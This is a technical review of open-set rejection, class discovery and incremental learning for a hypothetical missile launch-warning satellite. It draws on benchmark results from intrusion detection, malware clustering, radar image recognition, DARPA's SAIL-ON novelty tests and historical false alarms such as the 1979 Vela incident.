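Replay reduces forgetting by mixing stored examples of old classes into the training data. Another approach is to freeze the network that produces the embeddings. *Hyperbolic Prototype Routing for Rehearsal-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a common version that freezes a large pretrained network and trains only small added modules.

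If each class is represented by a prototype, such as the class mean in nearest non-outlier, old and new classes don't compete over weights. Prototypes work best with a frozen network, though. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that stored prototypes stop matching current embeddings if the network changes. A system that has kept some old examples can recalculate the prototypes.

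Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, measured forgetting on CIFAR-100, adding its 100 classes in 5, 10 or 20 stages. Forgetting is how far accuracy on earlier classes falls from its best level, in percentage points. These are averages over the three versions:

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all old and new data | 70.3 | 4.4 |
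| iCaRL: replay and class prototypes | 44.3 | 11.3 |
| BiC: replay, with a correction for favouring recent classes | 45.5 | 17.3 |
| Plain replay | 34.6 | 36.7 |
| EWC: a penalty for changing important weights | 10.3 | 76.9 |

The replay methods stored 2,000 of the 50,000 training images. Another option is to expand the network. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) reports that its expanding network lost 3.59% accuracy at the first added stage on CIFAR-100, compared with 9.07% for a rival method.

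Freezing the embedding does not by itself prevent forgetting, because the weights that turn embeddings into logits can still change. In *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?*, Gao (2026) tested this with frozen networks that represent proteins. For one of these networks, tested on 348 classes of enzyme reaction, forgetting was 76.3 points without protection, 23.0 with replay and 5.8 with FeCAM, a prototype method.

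Low forgetting can also mean that a method learned little in the first place. On a larger collection with 4,788 classes, FeCAM's forgetting was only 3.4 points, but its accuracy on classes it had just learned was 59%, compared with 98% for replay. No method was reliable across all five frozen networks; one reached 74% accuracy with the first network but only 22% with another on the same classes.

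If the satellite's operators have kept their labelled recordings, they should probably retrain on all of them. This is practical with five classes, and it worked far better than every shortcut in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The shortcuts matter more for systems with thousands of classes, or for operators who can't keep old data.

### Two systems that join the steps

OpenGCD runs the whole cycle on embeddings from a frozen network:

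1. It stores an equal number of varied examples for each known class and fits a simple classifier to them.
2. It gives each input an "unknown" score of α × (1 − p), where p is the highest class probability, and rejects the input if this score exceeds p. With α at 2 and p at 0.6, the score is 0.8, so it rejects the input. This amounts to a threshold of α/(1 + α) on the probability, here 67%. (This α is a setting of OpenGCD, not the new-class share.)
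3. It groups the rejected inputs with guided k-means, using the stored examples. Rejected inputs that land in a known class's group return to that class.
4. A person corrects and names the remaining groups, and the system refits its classifier from scratch.

Gao and colleagues tested OpenGCD on CIFAR-100, starting with 40 classes and adding 20 at a time. With a support vector machine as the classifier, accuracy on all classes known at each stage fell from 91.9% to 87.7%, 85.4% and then 83.2%. Final accuracy on the original 40 classes was 83.6%. There was much less forgetting than with plain replay in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but OpenGCD also used a strong pretrained network and stored 20,000 examples instead of 2,000.

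Grouping was the weak step in OpenGCD. Gao and colleagues scored it by the harmonic mean of accuracy on known and new classes, which is low if either accuracy is low. The score fell from 62.6% to 38.9% over three rounds on CIFAR-100, and was once as low as 7.3% on birds. A person corrected the groups before every update, so these errors did not reach the classifier. The good final accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how OpenGCD would perform without that person.

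*OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rejects unfamiliar images, groups them and learns the new classes without a person's involvement. In a test on satellite and aerial images, it first learned 94 classes from labelled images, with an accuracy of 91.3%. It then received unlabelled images from both the known classes and 95 new ones. Afterwards, its accuracy over all 189 classes was between 28.9% and 51.3%, depending on the combination of methods used. The best combination was a threshold on the maximum logit followed by iCaRL.

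Xiang and colleagues attribute the loss to noise in the new classes. This is plausible because their rejection step scored only 55% to 64% on new-class images, so the later steps had poor input. But ordinary forgetting must explain part of the loss, because EWC ended 21 points below iCaRL with the same rejection method. A run with correct labels for the new classes would separate the two causes.

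*OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) also discovers classes and then learns them, without a fixed list of classes. The paper reports a highest average accuracy of 82.5% over four rounds and a minimum of 65.9%. These results are hard to compare with OpenHAIV's because the data and scoring differ.

### How errors compound

A mistake in one step becomes training data for the next. At the looser threshold, the satellite wrongly flags about 50 ordinary detections a day, and many of them may be known missiles seen through haze. These resemble each other, so they can form a distinct group. If an analyst mistakes the group for a second new weapon, the classifier learns hazy missiles as a separate class and starts reporting ordinary launches as a new threat.

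This error is hard to notice later because the system no longer flags hazy missiles as unknown, so the measured false alarm rate falls and the update looks like an improvement. Replay then repeats the wrong labels at every later update, and the false class influences the next round of grouping. OpenGCD partly guards against this by returning rejected inputs to known classes, but this works only if the stored examples include some hazy missiles.

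A mixed group can also put the classifier's boundary in the wrong place. If known missiles average 0 on a single measurement and the new weapon averages 10, a nearest-mean classifier should put the boundary at 5. But if the group contains 40 weapon tests at 10 and 20 hazy missiles at 4, its average is 8 and the boundary moves to 4. The classifier will then label a known missile at 4.5 as the new weapon.

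### Tests before the updated classifier goes live

The operators should keep some labelled recordings out of training and use them for these tests:

1. Compare accuracy on each old class before and after the update. An overall average can hide a large loss on a rare class.
2. Test the new class on recordings that the classifier hasn't trained on, preferably from different days. If it labels 15 out of 15 correctly, the operators can be 95% confident that its accuracy on such recordings is at least 82%.
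3. Set the rejection threshold again and measure the false alarm rate for every class. The new weapon now counts as known, so flagging it as unknown is an error.
4. Measure the detection rate on classes that the classifier still doesn't know.
5. Run the old and new versions side by side on incoming data, and have an analyst review the detections on which they disagree.

After a class is added, the old threshold can reject too many inputs or too few. Suppose a known missile has logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0.5, which give it a probability of 92.7%. If the update adds a fifth logit of 3 and leaves the others alone, the probability falls to 82.3%, so a 90% threshold that accepted this missile before would now reject it. If the threshold is on the maximum logit instead, and the old logits stay the same, an extra class can raise the highest logit but not lower it, so the old threshold will flag fewer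 inputs and may miss more new weapons.

Resetting the threshold can't fix a score that no longer separates known classes from new ones. After each update, Gupta and colleagues tested how well the network rejected classes it had not yet learned. On CIFAR-100, split into ten stages, with the highest softmax probability as the score, AUROC averaged 74 for training on all data and 65 for plain replay.

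Methods with higher accuracy were not always better at rejecting unknown classes. LwF averaged 46% accuracy and an AUROC of 61, while DynamicER averaged 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 58. Simple scores, such as the highest probability and the maximum logit, were the most dependable after updates. OpenMax and the Mahalanobis distance usually did much worse because they rely on stored statistics about embeddings, and the embeddings keep changing. Operators need to recalibrate these two methods after every update.

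To test detection of unknown classes, the satellite's operators could hold out aircraft, as in a benchmark, but repeat the whole update without them. They should also include recordings from different sensors and conditions. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on the original 94 classes, for new classes that resembled known ones, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 89 on ordinary colour images but only 62 on infrared images.

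## Results from intrusion detection, malware and radar

Most of the results so far come from photographs of birds, cars and everyday objects. Researchers have also tried these methods on network attacks, malware and radar images of military vehicles, which are the closest public substitutes for the launch-warning problem.

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for attacks. It usually works with flows, each of which summarizes one connection between two computers by its duration, packet count and similar measurements. In this field, a "zero-day" attack usually means one whose type was missing from the training data. A system can mistake such an attack for harmless traffic, label it as a familiar attack or flag it as unknown. Only the first outcome leaves the operators without an alarm, so many studies count the other two as successes.

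### Holding out whole families of attacks

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested four models on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic from 2017. Two of the models, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. Each model learned to separate harmless flows from attacks, with a threshold set for a false alarm rate of 1%. (On a network with a million harmless flows a day, that is still 10,000 false alarms.)

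When all six families of attack were in the training data, every model detected at least 99.9% of attacks. Zaro then removed one family at a time, retrained the models and measured how many of the missing family's flows they caught. These are averages over five runs, in percent:

| Family held out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods from one source (DoS) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
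| Floods from many sources (DDoS) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Attacks on websites | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

All the models caught DDoS attacks, probably because the training data still included DoS attacks, which look similar. But the neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS flows after training on DDoS.

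The results also varied greatly between runs, which used different random samples of the data. The transformer caught 88% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught over 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The botnet and website figures are especially uncertain because each run tested only 221 botnet flows and 32 website flows.

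AUROC scores did not reflect most of these failures. On held-out families, XGBoost had an average AUROC of 0.966 and the random forest 0.963, although the random forest caught nearly twice as many attacks. For port scans, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but detected about 10% of them, because it ranked most of the scans above most harmless flows but below the 1% of harmless flows it scored as most unusual.

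Detectors trained only on harmless traffic had the same difficulty. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an isolation forest caught 10.5% of attacks on average and an autoencoder caught 4.6%, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. Harmless traffic includes many odd flows, and an attack has to look odder than 99% of harmless flows to be detected at that rate.

Zaro also tried a simple form of open-set recognition. The tree models learned each known family as a separate class, and the system raised an alarm if the model predicted an attack class or if it predicted the harmless class with a low probability. Average detection rose to 52.7% for XGBoost but fell to 67.0% for the random forest. More elaborate rejection methods might do better.

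Training on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and testing on the latest 30% made the results slightly worse. The three models in this test caught 70%, 37% and 18% of held-out attacks, and their false alarm rates rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. On similar traffic from 2018, the same three caught 83%, 71% and 28%. XGBoost's large improvement, from 37% to 71%, suggests that a model's results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another.

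Studies of the same dataset can disagree. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) held out botnet traffic and infiltration, an attack that resembles ordinary web browsing. Its models detected none of the 159 held-out flows, nearly all of which were botnet traffic. Its random forest had an AUROC of 0.43, worse than chance, whereas Zaro's random forest detected 94% of botnet flows. AUROC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, so the difference probably comes from the data or the training. The models' weighted F1, a common summary score, stayed above 0.97 even though they missed every held-out flow, because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless.

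### Methods designed to reject unknown attacks

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, tried to combine the strengths of classifiers and anomaly detectors. Classifiers learn from known attacks but tend to miss new ones, while anomaly detectors ignore known attacks and raise many false alarms. Their method uses known attacks only to show the network what harmless traffic is not. For each harmless flow, the loss is

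loss = (average of d² over other harmless flows) + (average of (1 − d)² over attacks)

Here d measures the angle between two embeddings. It is 0 if they point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A d of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 if the other flow is harmless and 0.64 if it is an attack. Training therefore gathers harmless traffic around one direction and pushes known attacks to the opposite side. At test time, the system flags flows that are far from the average harmless direction.

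The data were another corrected version of the 2017 traffic, with 11 known types of attack. Two other types were held out: Heartbleed, which reads a server's memory through a flaw in encryption software, and SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database. The method had an average AUROC of 0.997 on these two, compared with 0.936 for the best earlier method. At a detection rate of 95%, its average false alarm rate was 0.5%, compared with 11.9% for the earlier method.

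An ordinary neural classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 on SQL injection but only 0.07 on Heartbleed. The training data included two other types of website attack, so SQL injection was probably not very new to the classifier. Some anomaly detectors did well only on Heartbleed, while the new method did well on both.

In an extended version, each known class has its own embedding space, and the system rejects flows that fit none of the classes but does not group the rejected flows. Its AUROC for distinguishing unknown attacks from known classes was 0.974, compared with 0.801 for the best competing method and 0.720 for OpenMax.

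The evidence is weaker than these scores suggest. The smallest attack classes in the dataset have about 11 flows, and Zaro excluded Heartbleed from the other corrected version because 11 flows were too few for a separate test. The margin between new attacks and harmless traffic may also be small. Under the theory behind the extended version, new attacks should lie at right angles to the known classes, a distance of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. In a check with two other attacks held out, known attacks lay at an average distance of 1.92 from the centre of harmless traffic, but new attacks averaged only 0.04. They were still distinguishable from harmless flows, which averaged 0.004.

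*RPM-Net* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied reciprocal points to network traffic. These points represent what each known class is not. On the 2017 data, the system learned harmless traffic and four types of attack, and the test included four unknown types. On a second collection, UNSW-NB15, it learned six classes, and the test included three unknown ones. RPM-Net also only rejects unknown traffic and does not sort it into new classes.

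| Method | AUROC, 2017 data | Precision-recall area, 2017 data | AUROC, UNSW-NB15 | Precision-recall area, UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.707 | 0.105 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Extreme value machine | 0.960 | 0.297 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| RPM-Net | 0.960 | 0.652 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

(The precision-recall area treats unknown attacks as the positive class.)

On the 2017 data, RPM-Net and the extreme value machine, an older method, had the same AUROC, but RPM-Net's precision-recall area was more than twice as large, so more of its highest-ranked flows were really unknown. On UNSW-NB15, RPM-Net's AUROC was lower but its precision-recall area was even larger, probably because unknown attacks made up a larger share of that test. Adding a term that makes each class more compact raised RPM-Net's AUROC to 0.974 on the 2017 data and 0.885 on UNSW-NB15.

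Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a second model to predict when a classifier was wrong and used its output as a score for detecting unknown traffic. They held out DoS attacks from the 2017 data and tested on equal parts known and unknown traffic. The method with the highest AUROC (0.745) caught only 14.5% of DoS traffic at a false alarm rate of 5%. A simpler score, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, had a lower AUROC (0.710) but caught 21.2%. When they held out one slow type of DoS attack from a newer collection of traffic from household and office devices, the best method had an AUROC of 0.938 and caught 59%.

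With a detection rate of 14.5% and a false alarm rate of 5%, about 74% of flagged inputs belong to new classes in this test, where half of all inputs do. Only 0.6% would if new classes were as rare as they were for the satellite. However, the test was unusually hard in another respect, because Tran and colleagues selected the known traffic so that the classifier had mislabelled about one input in six, far more than its normal error rate.

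*DataZoo* (2023), a paper presenting tools for traffic experiments, warned that nobody could compare methods for rejecting unknown traffic because each study used different data. Many studies now use the same 2017 traffic, but they hold out different attacks, clean the data differently and report different measures, so their results are still hard to compare.

### Learning the attacks that a system rejects

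Lian and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *MI2DAS*, went beyond rejection with a three-layer system for industrial networks. They tested it on Edge-IIoTset, a collection with harmless traffic and 14 types of attack:

1. A model of harmless traffic flags anything unusual. It caught every attack in a test with equal numbers of harmless and attack flows, with a false alarm rate of 9.5%. If only one flow in 100 were an attack, about 10% of its flags would be real.
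2. Another detector separates known attacks from unknown ones, which go into a pool.
3. The system learns the new types of attack in the pool with the help of a few labelled examples.

For the second layer, Lian and Guerra-Manzanares tested every split of the 14 types into known and unknown for several numbers of known types, including all 3,432 ways of choosing seven. This largely rules out a lucky choice of held-out classes as the explanation for the results. One detector, a Gaussian mixture model, correctly recognized 81.3% of known attacks as known. Another, which looks for inputs in sparse regions, correctly flagged 88.2% of unknown attacks. Each detector favours one side of the task, so the two figures don't show how well a single detector can do both.

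The third layer worked best with self-training, in which a classifier learns from the known attacks and the labelled examples, labels the rest of the pool and adds its most confident predictions to the training data. Starting with four known types and learning the other ten at once, it reached an accuracy of 90.0% and a macro-F1 score of 88.6% over all 14. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 90.0% as the macro-F1.) Asking experts to label the most uncertain flows gave a macro-F1 of only 83.0%.

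In a more gradual version, the system learned the ten new types over four updates. Its macro-F1 score fell modestly, from 91.3% after the first update to 88.5% after the last. Without the machine-labelled flows, it ended at 86.4%. However, the pool already contained all the new attacks, so mistakes by the first two layers did not affect the result.

MI2DAS doesn't group the pooled attacks into families. It learns which new types exist from labelled examples, so a person has to identify those types first. OCN, a 2021 system, was intended to discover and learn unknown attacks as well as detect them. Zhang and colleagues included OCN in their comparison but tested only its rejection step, which had an AUROC of 0.906 on the 2017 data and 0.782 on UNSW-NB15.

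Labels can greatly improve results once a system has flagged an attack. *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (S, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 system that flagged unfamiliar traffic, had people label it and added it to the training data. Recall on initially unknown attacks rose from 41.2% to 99.8%. The classifier had by then been trained on examples of these attacks, so the second figure measures how well it learned them rather than its ability to detect new ones.

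Labelled examples of other attacks can help too, but less. *Jev-IDS* (2026) compared a detector called JEV with Gemini, Google's language model, on attacks that were missing from the labelled examples. With no examples, JEV caught 62.2% of these attacks and Gemini 68.7%. In the setting with the fewest examples, JEV caught 74.7% and Gemini 71.3%. A random forest caught every new attack in that setting, but only 59.8% of all its alarms were real. Adding more examples did not improve JEV further.

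### Malware families

Grouping is much more common in malware research, because analysts already sort malicious programs into families with shared code or behaviour. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (Mocko et al., 2025) reports that the usual way to find a new family is to filter out known malware with a classifier and then cluster the rest. The satellite's operators would use the same sequence of rejection and grouping.

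Evidence on how well clustering works is patchy. S and colleagues reviewed the field and found that k-means is the most common method, and that how researchers scale the measurements usually matters more than which of several similar algorithms they use. Many studies use small or old datasets, and very few consider changes over time or wrong labels. The review's table of 13 studies that use k-means and related methods gives no dataset size for nine of them. One of the better documented studies clustered 20,000 programs from 20 families, but the families were balanced in size, and new families in the wild would not be.

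Most of this work also clusters malware alone. Mocko et al. found only one earlier study that clustered harmless programs along with malicious ones. A buffer of flagged inputs will contain both, and harmless inputs can form several groups of their own. In *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, Wilkinson and Thomson (2025) clustered the harmless traffic in three intrusion datasets, including the 2017 one, and found that different methods divided it differently. An analyst searching such groups for new attacks would have to rule out many that were only unusual kinds of normal activity.

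Malware is a good test of novelty because researchers can sort samples by date, train on the older ones and test on families that appeared later. *AndroTruth* (2025) did this with Android malware labelled from experts' technical reports. Classifiers did substantially worse on later samples than in tests that mixed samples from all dates, even when the families were known. So part of the difficulty is that known families change, and a rejection step could wrongly flag the changed samples as new.

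The methods still recovered some of the true grouping among families absent from training. But Meta-MAMC tended to assign new families to a few known ones. It gave its most common label to between 24% and 33% of the new samples. A satellite classifier with the same tendency might report a third of its recordings of several new weapons as the same known missile.

*EMBER2024* (2025) tested the simpler task of deciding whether a program was malicious. Of the malicious test files, 2,709 came from 75 families that were not in the training data. The test also included 303,000 harmless files, so the new malware made up about 0.9% of the total, a far more realistic share than half. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, which is good but clearly worse than on familiar malware. This shows that new families often share enough with old ones for a classifier to recognize them as harmful,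 but not that it can tell they are new.

### Radar images of vehicles

Radar is closer to the satellite's problem because the sensor records physical signals from military equipment. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. The classifier learned seven of them and had to reject the other three: the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 troop carrier and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. The known vehicles included the T-62 and the BTR-60, older relatives of the T-72 and the BTR-70, so the test was not trivially easy.

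One method for radar images combines reciprocal points with image filters based on how metal objects scatter radar waves. Its accuracy over known and unknown vehicles was 89.0%, compared with 86.7% for the maximum logit and 73.7% for OpenMax. As a rough comparison, a classifier that labelled every known vehicle correctly and never rejected anything would score 76%, because known vehicles make up that share of the test images. As with photographs, the simple maximum logit was nearly as accurate as the specialized method.

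The conditions were very favourable because the training and test images show the same single vehicle of each type, and the radar looked down at nearly the same angle, 17 degrees in training and 15 in testing. A classifier could therefore succeed by recognizing one particular tank instead of its type, and might then reject another tank of the same type as unknown. The satellite's classifier could make the same mistake if all its recordings of a known missile came from one launch site.

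Xiao and colleagues leave sorting unknown vehicles into new categories for future work. They cite a 2019 system by Dang and colleagues that detected new categories in the same images and learned them in stages. *Unlocking Optical Prior* (2026) addressed generalized category discovery in radar images, using knowledge transferred from ordinary photographs.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in public datasets were not designed to evade the detector under test, as a real attacker's might be. *An Adaptable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System to Zero-Day Attacks* (2021) found that its model rejected unknown attacks well when they clearly differed from known ones, but often mislabelled those that resembled a known attack as that attack. A mislabelled attack of this kind would still raise an alarm on a network, but an attack that resembled harmless traffic would not.

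Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, but the altered versions were far easier to detect. Even when the changes at most roughly doubled a typical measurement, the four models caught 90.9% to 99.7% of the altered attacks. The transformer caught 94.6% of them, but only 22.8% of attacks from held-out families. Blends of two known attacks were also a poor substitute, since the models caught 71% to 95% of them.

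With larger changes, the convolutional network's detection rate fell to 18.7% and the transformer's to 66.7%, while both tree models stayed above 99%. An exact mathematical search confirmed that almost no permitted change could get an attack past the tree models. But XGBoost, one of those tree models, missed 60% of attacks from held-out families. A developer who tests only altered copies of known attacks could therefore be badly misled about how well a model detects new ones. Zaro changed the measurements directly, so some of the altered flows might be impossible to produce on a real network.

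Variants that attackers really could produce can also evade detectors. *KnowML* (2025) tested intrusion detectors on different ways of carrying out related attacks. Detectors built on a narrow picture of the attack often missed even variants that greatly increased traffic, which should have been easy to notice. Detectors that used a broader, organized body of knowledge about attack methods caught more than 94% in most of these tests. This suggests designers should use whatever they know about how an opponent might vary its methods, although such knowledge can't cover a method nobody has thought of.

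*EMBER2024* also includes malware that antivirus products initially failed to detect. On these files, its classifier had an AUROC of 0.95, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.57, compared with 0.90 for the new families. The comparison is rough because the numbers of files differ, but the classifier seems to have had more trouble detecting this malware than malware from the new families.

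There is little evidence about how well methods designed for rejection work against such opponents. Wilkie and colleagues say they have not tested theirs against adversarial attacks or with errors in the training data.

### DARPA's tests of novelty

DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, launched a programme called SAIL-ON to develop AI systems that can cope with unexpected situations, such as an adversary's surprise actions. Many of its tests involved agents, which are systems that choose actions, such as moves in a game. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), some teams created new situations, and others built agents that had to detect, characterize and adapt to them.

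This separation addressed a weakness of public datasets, where researchers know in advance which classes they will hold out. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) reports that testers in the programme's Monopoly tests used about 45 to 50 changes to the game and kept most of them secret. An agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, and the testers compared how often it won before and after the change. SAIL-ON also measured how long agents took to detect a change. *NovPhy* (2023), which tests physical reasoning, counts the tasks an agent needs before it reports the change, and the best possible score is 1.

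*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results for one Monopoly agent from an independent evaluator. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents, and a change introduced in one game stayed in force for the rest. The changes involved new kinds of things in the game (class), new properties of familiar things (attribute) or new ways of representing the game (representation). Before any change, the agent won 76.5% of its games. These are percentages:

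| Change | Detection, this agent | Detection, best competitor | Win rate, this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, easy | 40 | 20 | 71.1 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20 | 64.9 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 24 | 28.9 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80 | 70.5 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 90 | 94.4 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 | 20 | 61.5 |
| Representation, easy | 52 | 3.3 | 75.0 |
| Representation, medium | 32 | 13.3 | 78.1 |
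| Representation, hard | 32 | 20 | 81.6 |

The agent detected most changes to familiar properties but fewer than half of the new kinds of things, even in a game with fixed rules and complete records. How often it detected changes was also largely unrelated to how well it coped with them. It detected only 32% of the hard representation changes, yet won slightly more often than before. It detected 48% of the hard class changes, but its win rate fell to 28.9%. The best competitor won 43.2% of those games, although no competitor detected more than 24% of the changes.

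The Monopoly results have little direct bearing on classifying threats. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), who worked mainly at US Navy research centres, set out to bring the programme closer to military use. They began mapping the kinds of novelty that occur in military settings onto the programme's general theory, so that they could test SAIL-ON agents in those settings with the same methods as in the laboratory.

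## Choosing between rejection and discovery in a warning system

The launch-warning satellite could use rejection, discovery or both. In a reject-only design, the classifier flags unfamiliar detections and an analyst checks each flag as it comes in, but nobody compares it with earlier ones. A discover-only design stores all detections and groups them from time to time to look for new classes. A combined design flags unfamiliar detections immediately and groups the stored ones later. It uses the strict threshold to decide when to alert the person on duty and the loose one to decide what to store.

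As before, two of the day's 1,000 detections are weapon tests. The loose threshold flags 95% of the tests and about 50 ordinary detections, while the strict one flags half of the tests and about one ordinary detection. Suppose also that a group needs at least 20 examples, the lowest minimum in the range that worked best for Masud and colleagues. An analyst takes two minutes to check a recording and checks ten recordings from each of 20 groups.

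| | Reject only (loose threshold) | Discover only | Reject at once, group later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | Day 1 (99.75% likely) | Day 10 at the earliest | Day 1 (75% likely) or by day 3 (98% likely) |
| Tests needed | 1 | 20 | 1 for an alert, 20 for a group |
| Analyst time in a month | 52 hours | 7 hours for each round of grouping | 9 hours with one round of grouping |
| Knowledge after a month | 57 flagged tests among 1,500 false flags, with nothing to connect them | Perhaps a group of up to 60 tests | An early alert and perhaps a group of up to 57 tests |

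The discover-only design keeps every test, including the 5% that the loose threshold loses. But tests make up only 0.2% of the detections this design has to group, compared with 3.7% of those above the loose threshold, and k-means tends to merge such small groups into larger ones. The reject-only design gives the earliest alert but takes nearly six times as much analyst time as the combined one. It also leaves the grouping to the analyst, though an attentive one would probably notice after a few weeks that some of the odd recordings looked alike.

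### How long it takes to collect a group

The wait for a group depends on how often the weapon appears and how often the classifier flags it:

days needed = examples needed / (tests per day × detection rate)

Collecting 20 examples at the loose threshold takes 20 / (2 × 0.95), or about 11 days. By then the buffer also holds about 550 false flags. If the tests come at random times, averaging two a day, the wait will usually be between 7 and 15 days.

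Waiting longer makes the group larger but doesn't make the buffer any purer, because false flags accumulate at the same steady rate. Only a better score, a stricter threshold or a more frequent threat can change the ratio. These are the waits for 20 flagged examples:

| Frequency of tests | Loose threshold | False flags by then | Strict threshold | False flags by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 11 days | 550 | 20 days | 20 |
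| One a week | 21 weeks | 7,400 | 40 weeks | 280 |
| One a month | 21 months | 32,000 | 40 months | 1,200 |

Two tests a day is a generous assumption. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, the Soviet Union test-launched 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. Even if all of them had been the same new type, collecting 20 flagged examples would have taken four to five months.

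Space surveillance is an example of rejecting first and grouping later. When a radar track matches no object in the catalogue, analysts call it an uncorrelated track and try to link it with others. Alfriend's *A Dynamic Algorithm for Processing Uncorrelated Tracks* reported in 1997 that analysts typically did this by hand and that it took them a lot of time. Miller's *Special Perturbations Uncorrelated Track Processing* describes algorithms that do the grouping. One older method clusters tracks by the plane and period of their orbits, and two newer methods did better on a demanding test case.

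The US Space Force gives some of the resulting objects provisional numbers until it can identify them. McDowell, in *Analyst Objects*, counted just under 700 persistent ones in February 2022. The Space Force tracks these well enough to put them in its main catalogue but hasn't been able to link them to a known launch. So a group can be reliable but remain unnamed for a long time. Space surveillance also has an advantage over launch warning, because an object in orbit keeps coming back, whereas a missile test may never be repeated.

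### A salvo of 20

If the foreign state instead launches 20 of the new weapons within ten minutes, the loose threshold would flag 19 of them on average. But the weapons share a design, so the classifier may well flag nearly all or miss nearly all of them.

Ordinary detections produce a false flag only about every half hour, so nearly all the flags from those ten minutes would be real and easy to group. Even without rejection, the 20 launches would be among only about 27 detections, so a discover-only system could find them if it ran every few minutes. Counting flags might be enough to raise the alarm, because if false flags were independent, five would fall in the same ten-minute period only about once in seven months.

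False flags aren't independent, though, because one fault can cause many of them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes a case from 3 June 1980. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros in routine messages with 2s, so displays at two command posts showed incoming missiles. Staff concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no launches, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and different command posts were receiving different figures.

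A plausible pattern doesn't prove that an attack is real either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts how, in November 1979, a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack. Grouping would probably not have exposed the error, because a simulated attack is designed to look like a real one. Checking with the radar stations helped expose it, because their radars showed no missiles.

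In a real salvo, the system could report 19 similar launches of an unknown type but couldn't name the weapon. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine can arrive sooner. Analysts are unlikely to identify a new weapon in that time. The person on duty needs to know where the weapons are heading. The system can estimate that without knowing their type, at least if they don't manoeuvre.

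### A single event

Grouping doesn't help with a single launch, because there is nothing to group it with. Only rejection can help, and its flag would be mixed in with 50 false ones from the same day. Analysts might compare the event with older unexplained recordings, but a dispute from 1979 shows that this may not settle much.

On 22 September 1979, two light sensors on the US satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces such a flash because its fireball briefly turns opaque as it expands. A White House panel of eight scientists thought the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, because the two sensors disagreed about the second flash more than they had in earlier nuclear tests. The panel placed it in the "zoo", a group of a hundred or so unexplained signals from the Vela satellites,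 and suggested that debris from a meteoroid strike might have reflected sunlight into the sensors.

Wright and De Geer argue in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that the flash didn't fit with the other zoo signals, none of which had a first peak like that of a confirmed nuclear test. In a sample of 83 zoo signals, 39 were about as faint as the 1979 flash or fainter, and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds, as it did. If brightness and duration are independent, the share of zoo signals with both properties should be 39/83 × 3/83, or 1.7%, which is about one in 59. The paper gives one in 5,000, apparently because it divides by 83 one time too many. The corrected figure is much weaker evidence against the panel's explanation, although the shape of the first peak still counts against it.

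The comparison with known explosions also had a problem. A memory fault had cut off the second half of this satellite's recordings of nuclear tests from 1972 to 1978. Wright and De Geer point out that in the seven years before the flash, the satellite had no full recording of a confirmed explosion from both sensors. An ageing sensor might have caused the disagreement, but there were no recent examples to check this against. A warning system's records of known classes can go out of date in the same way.

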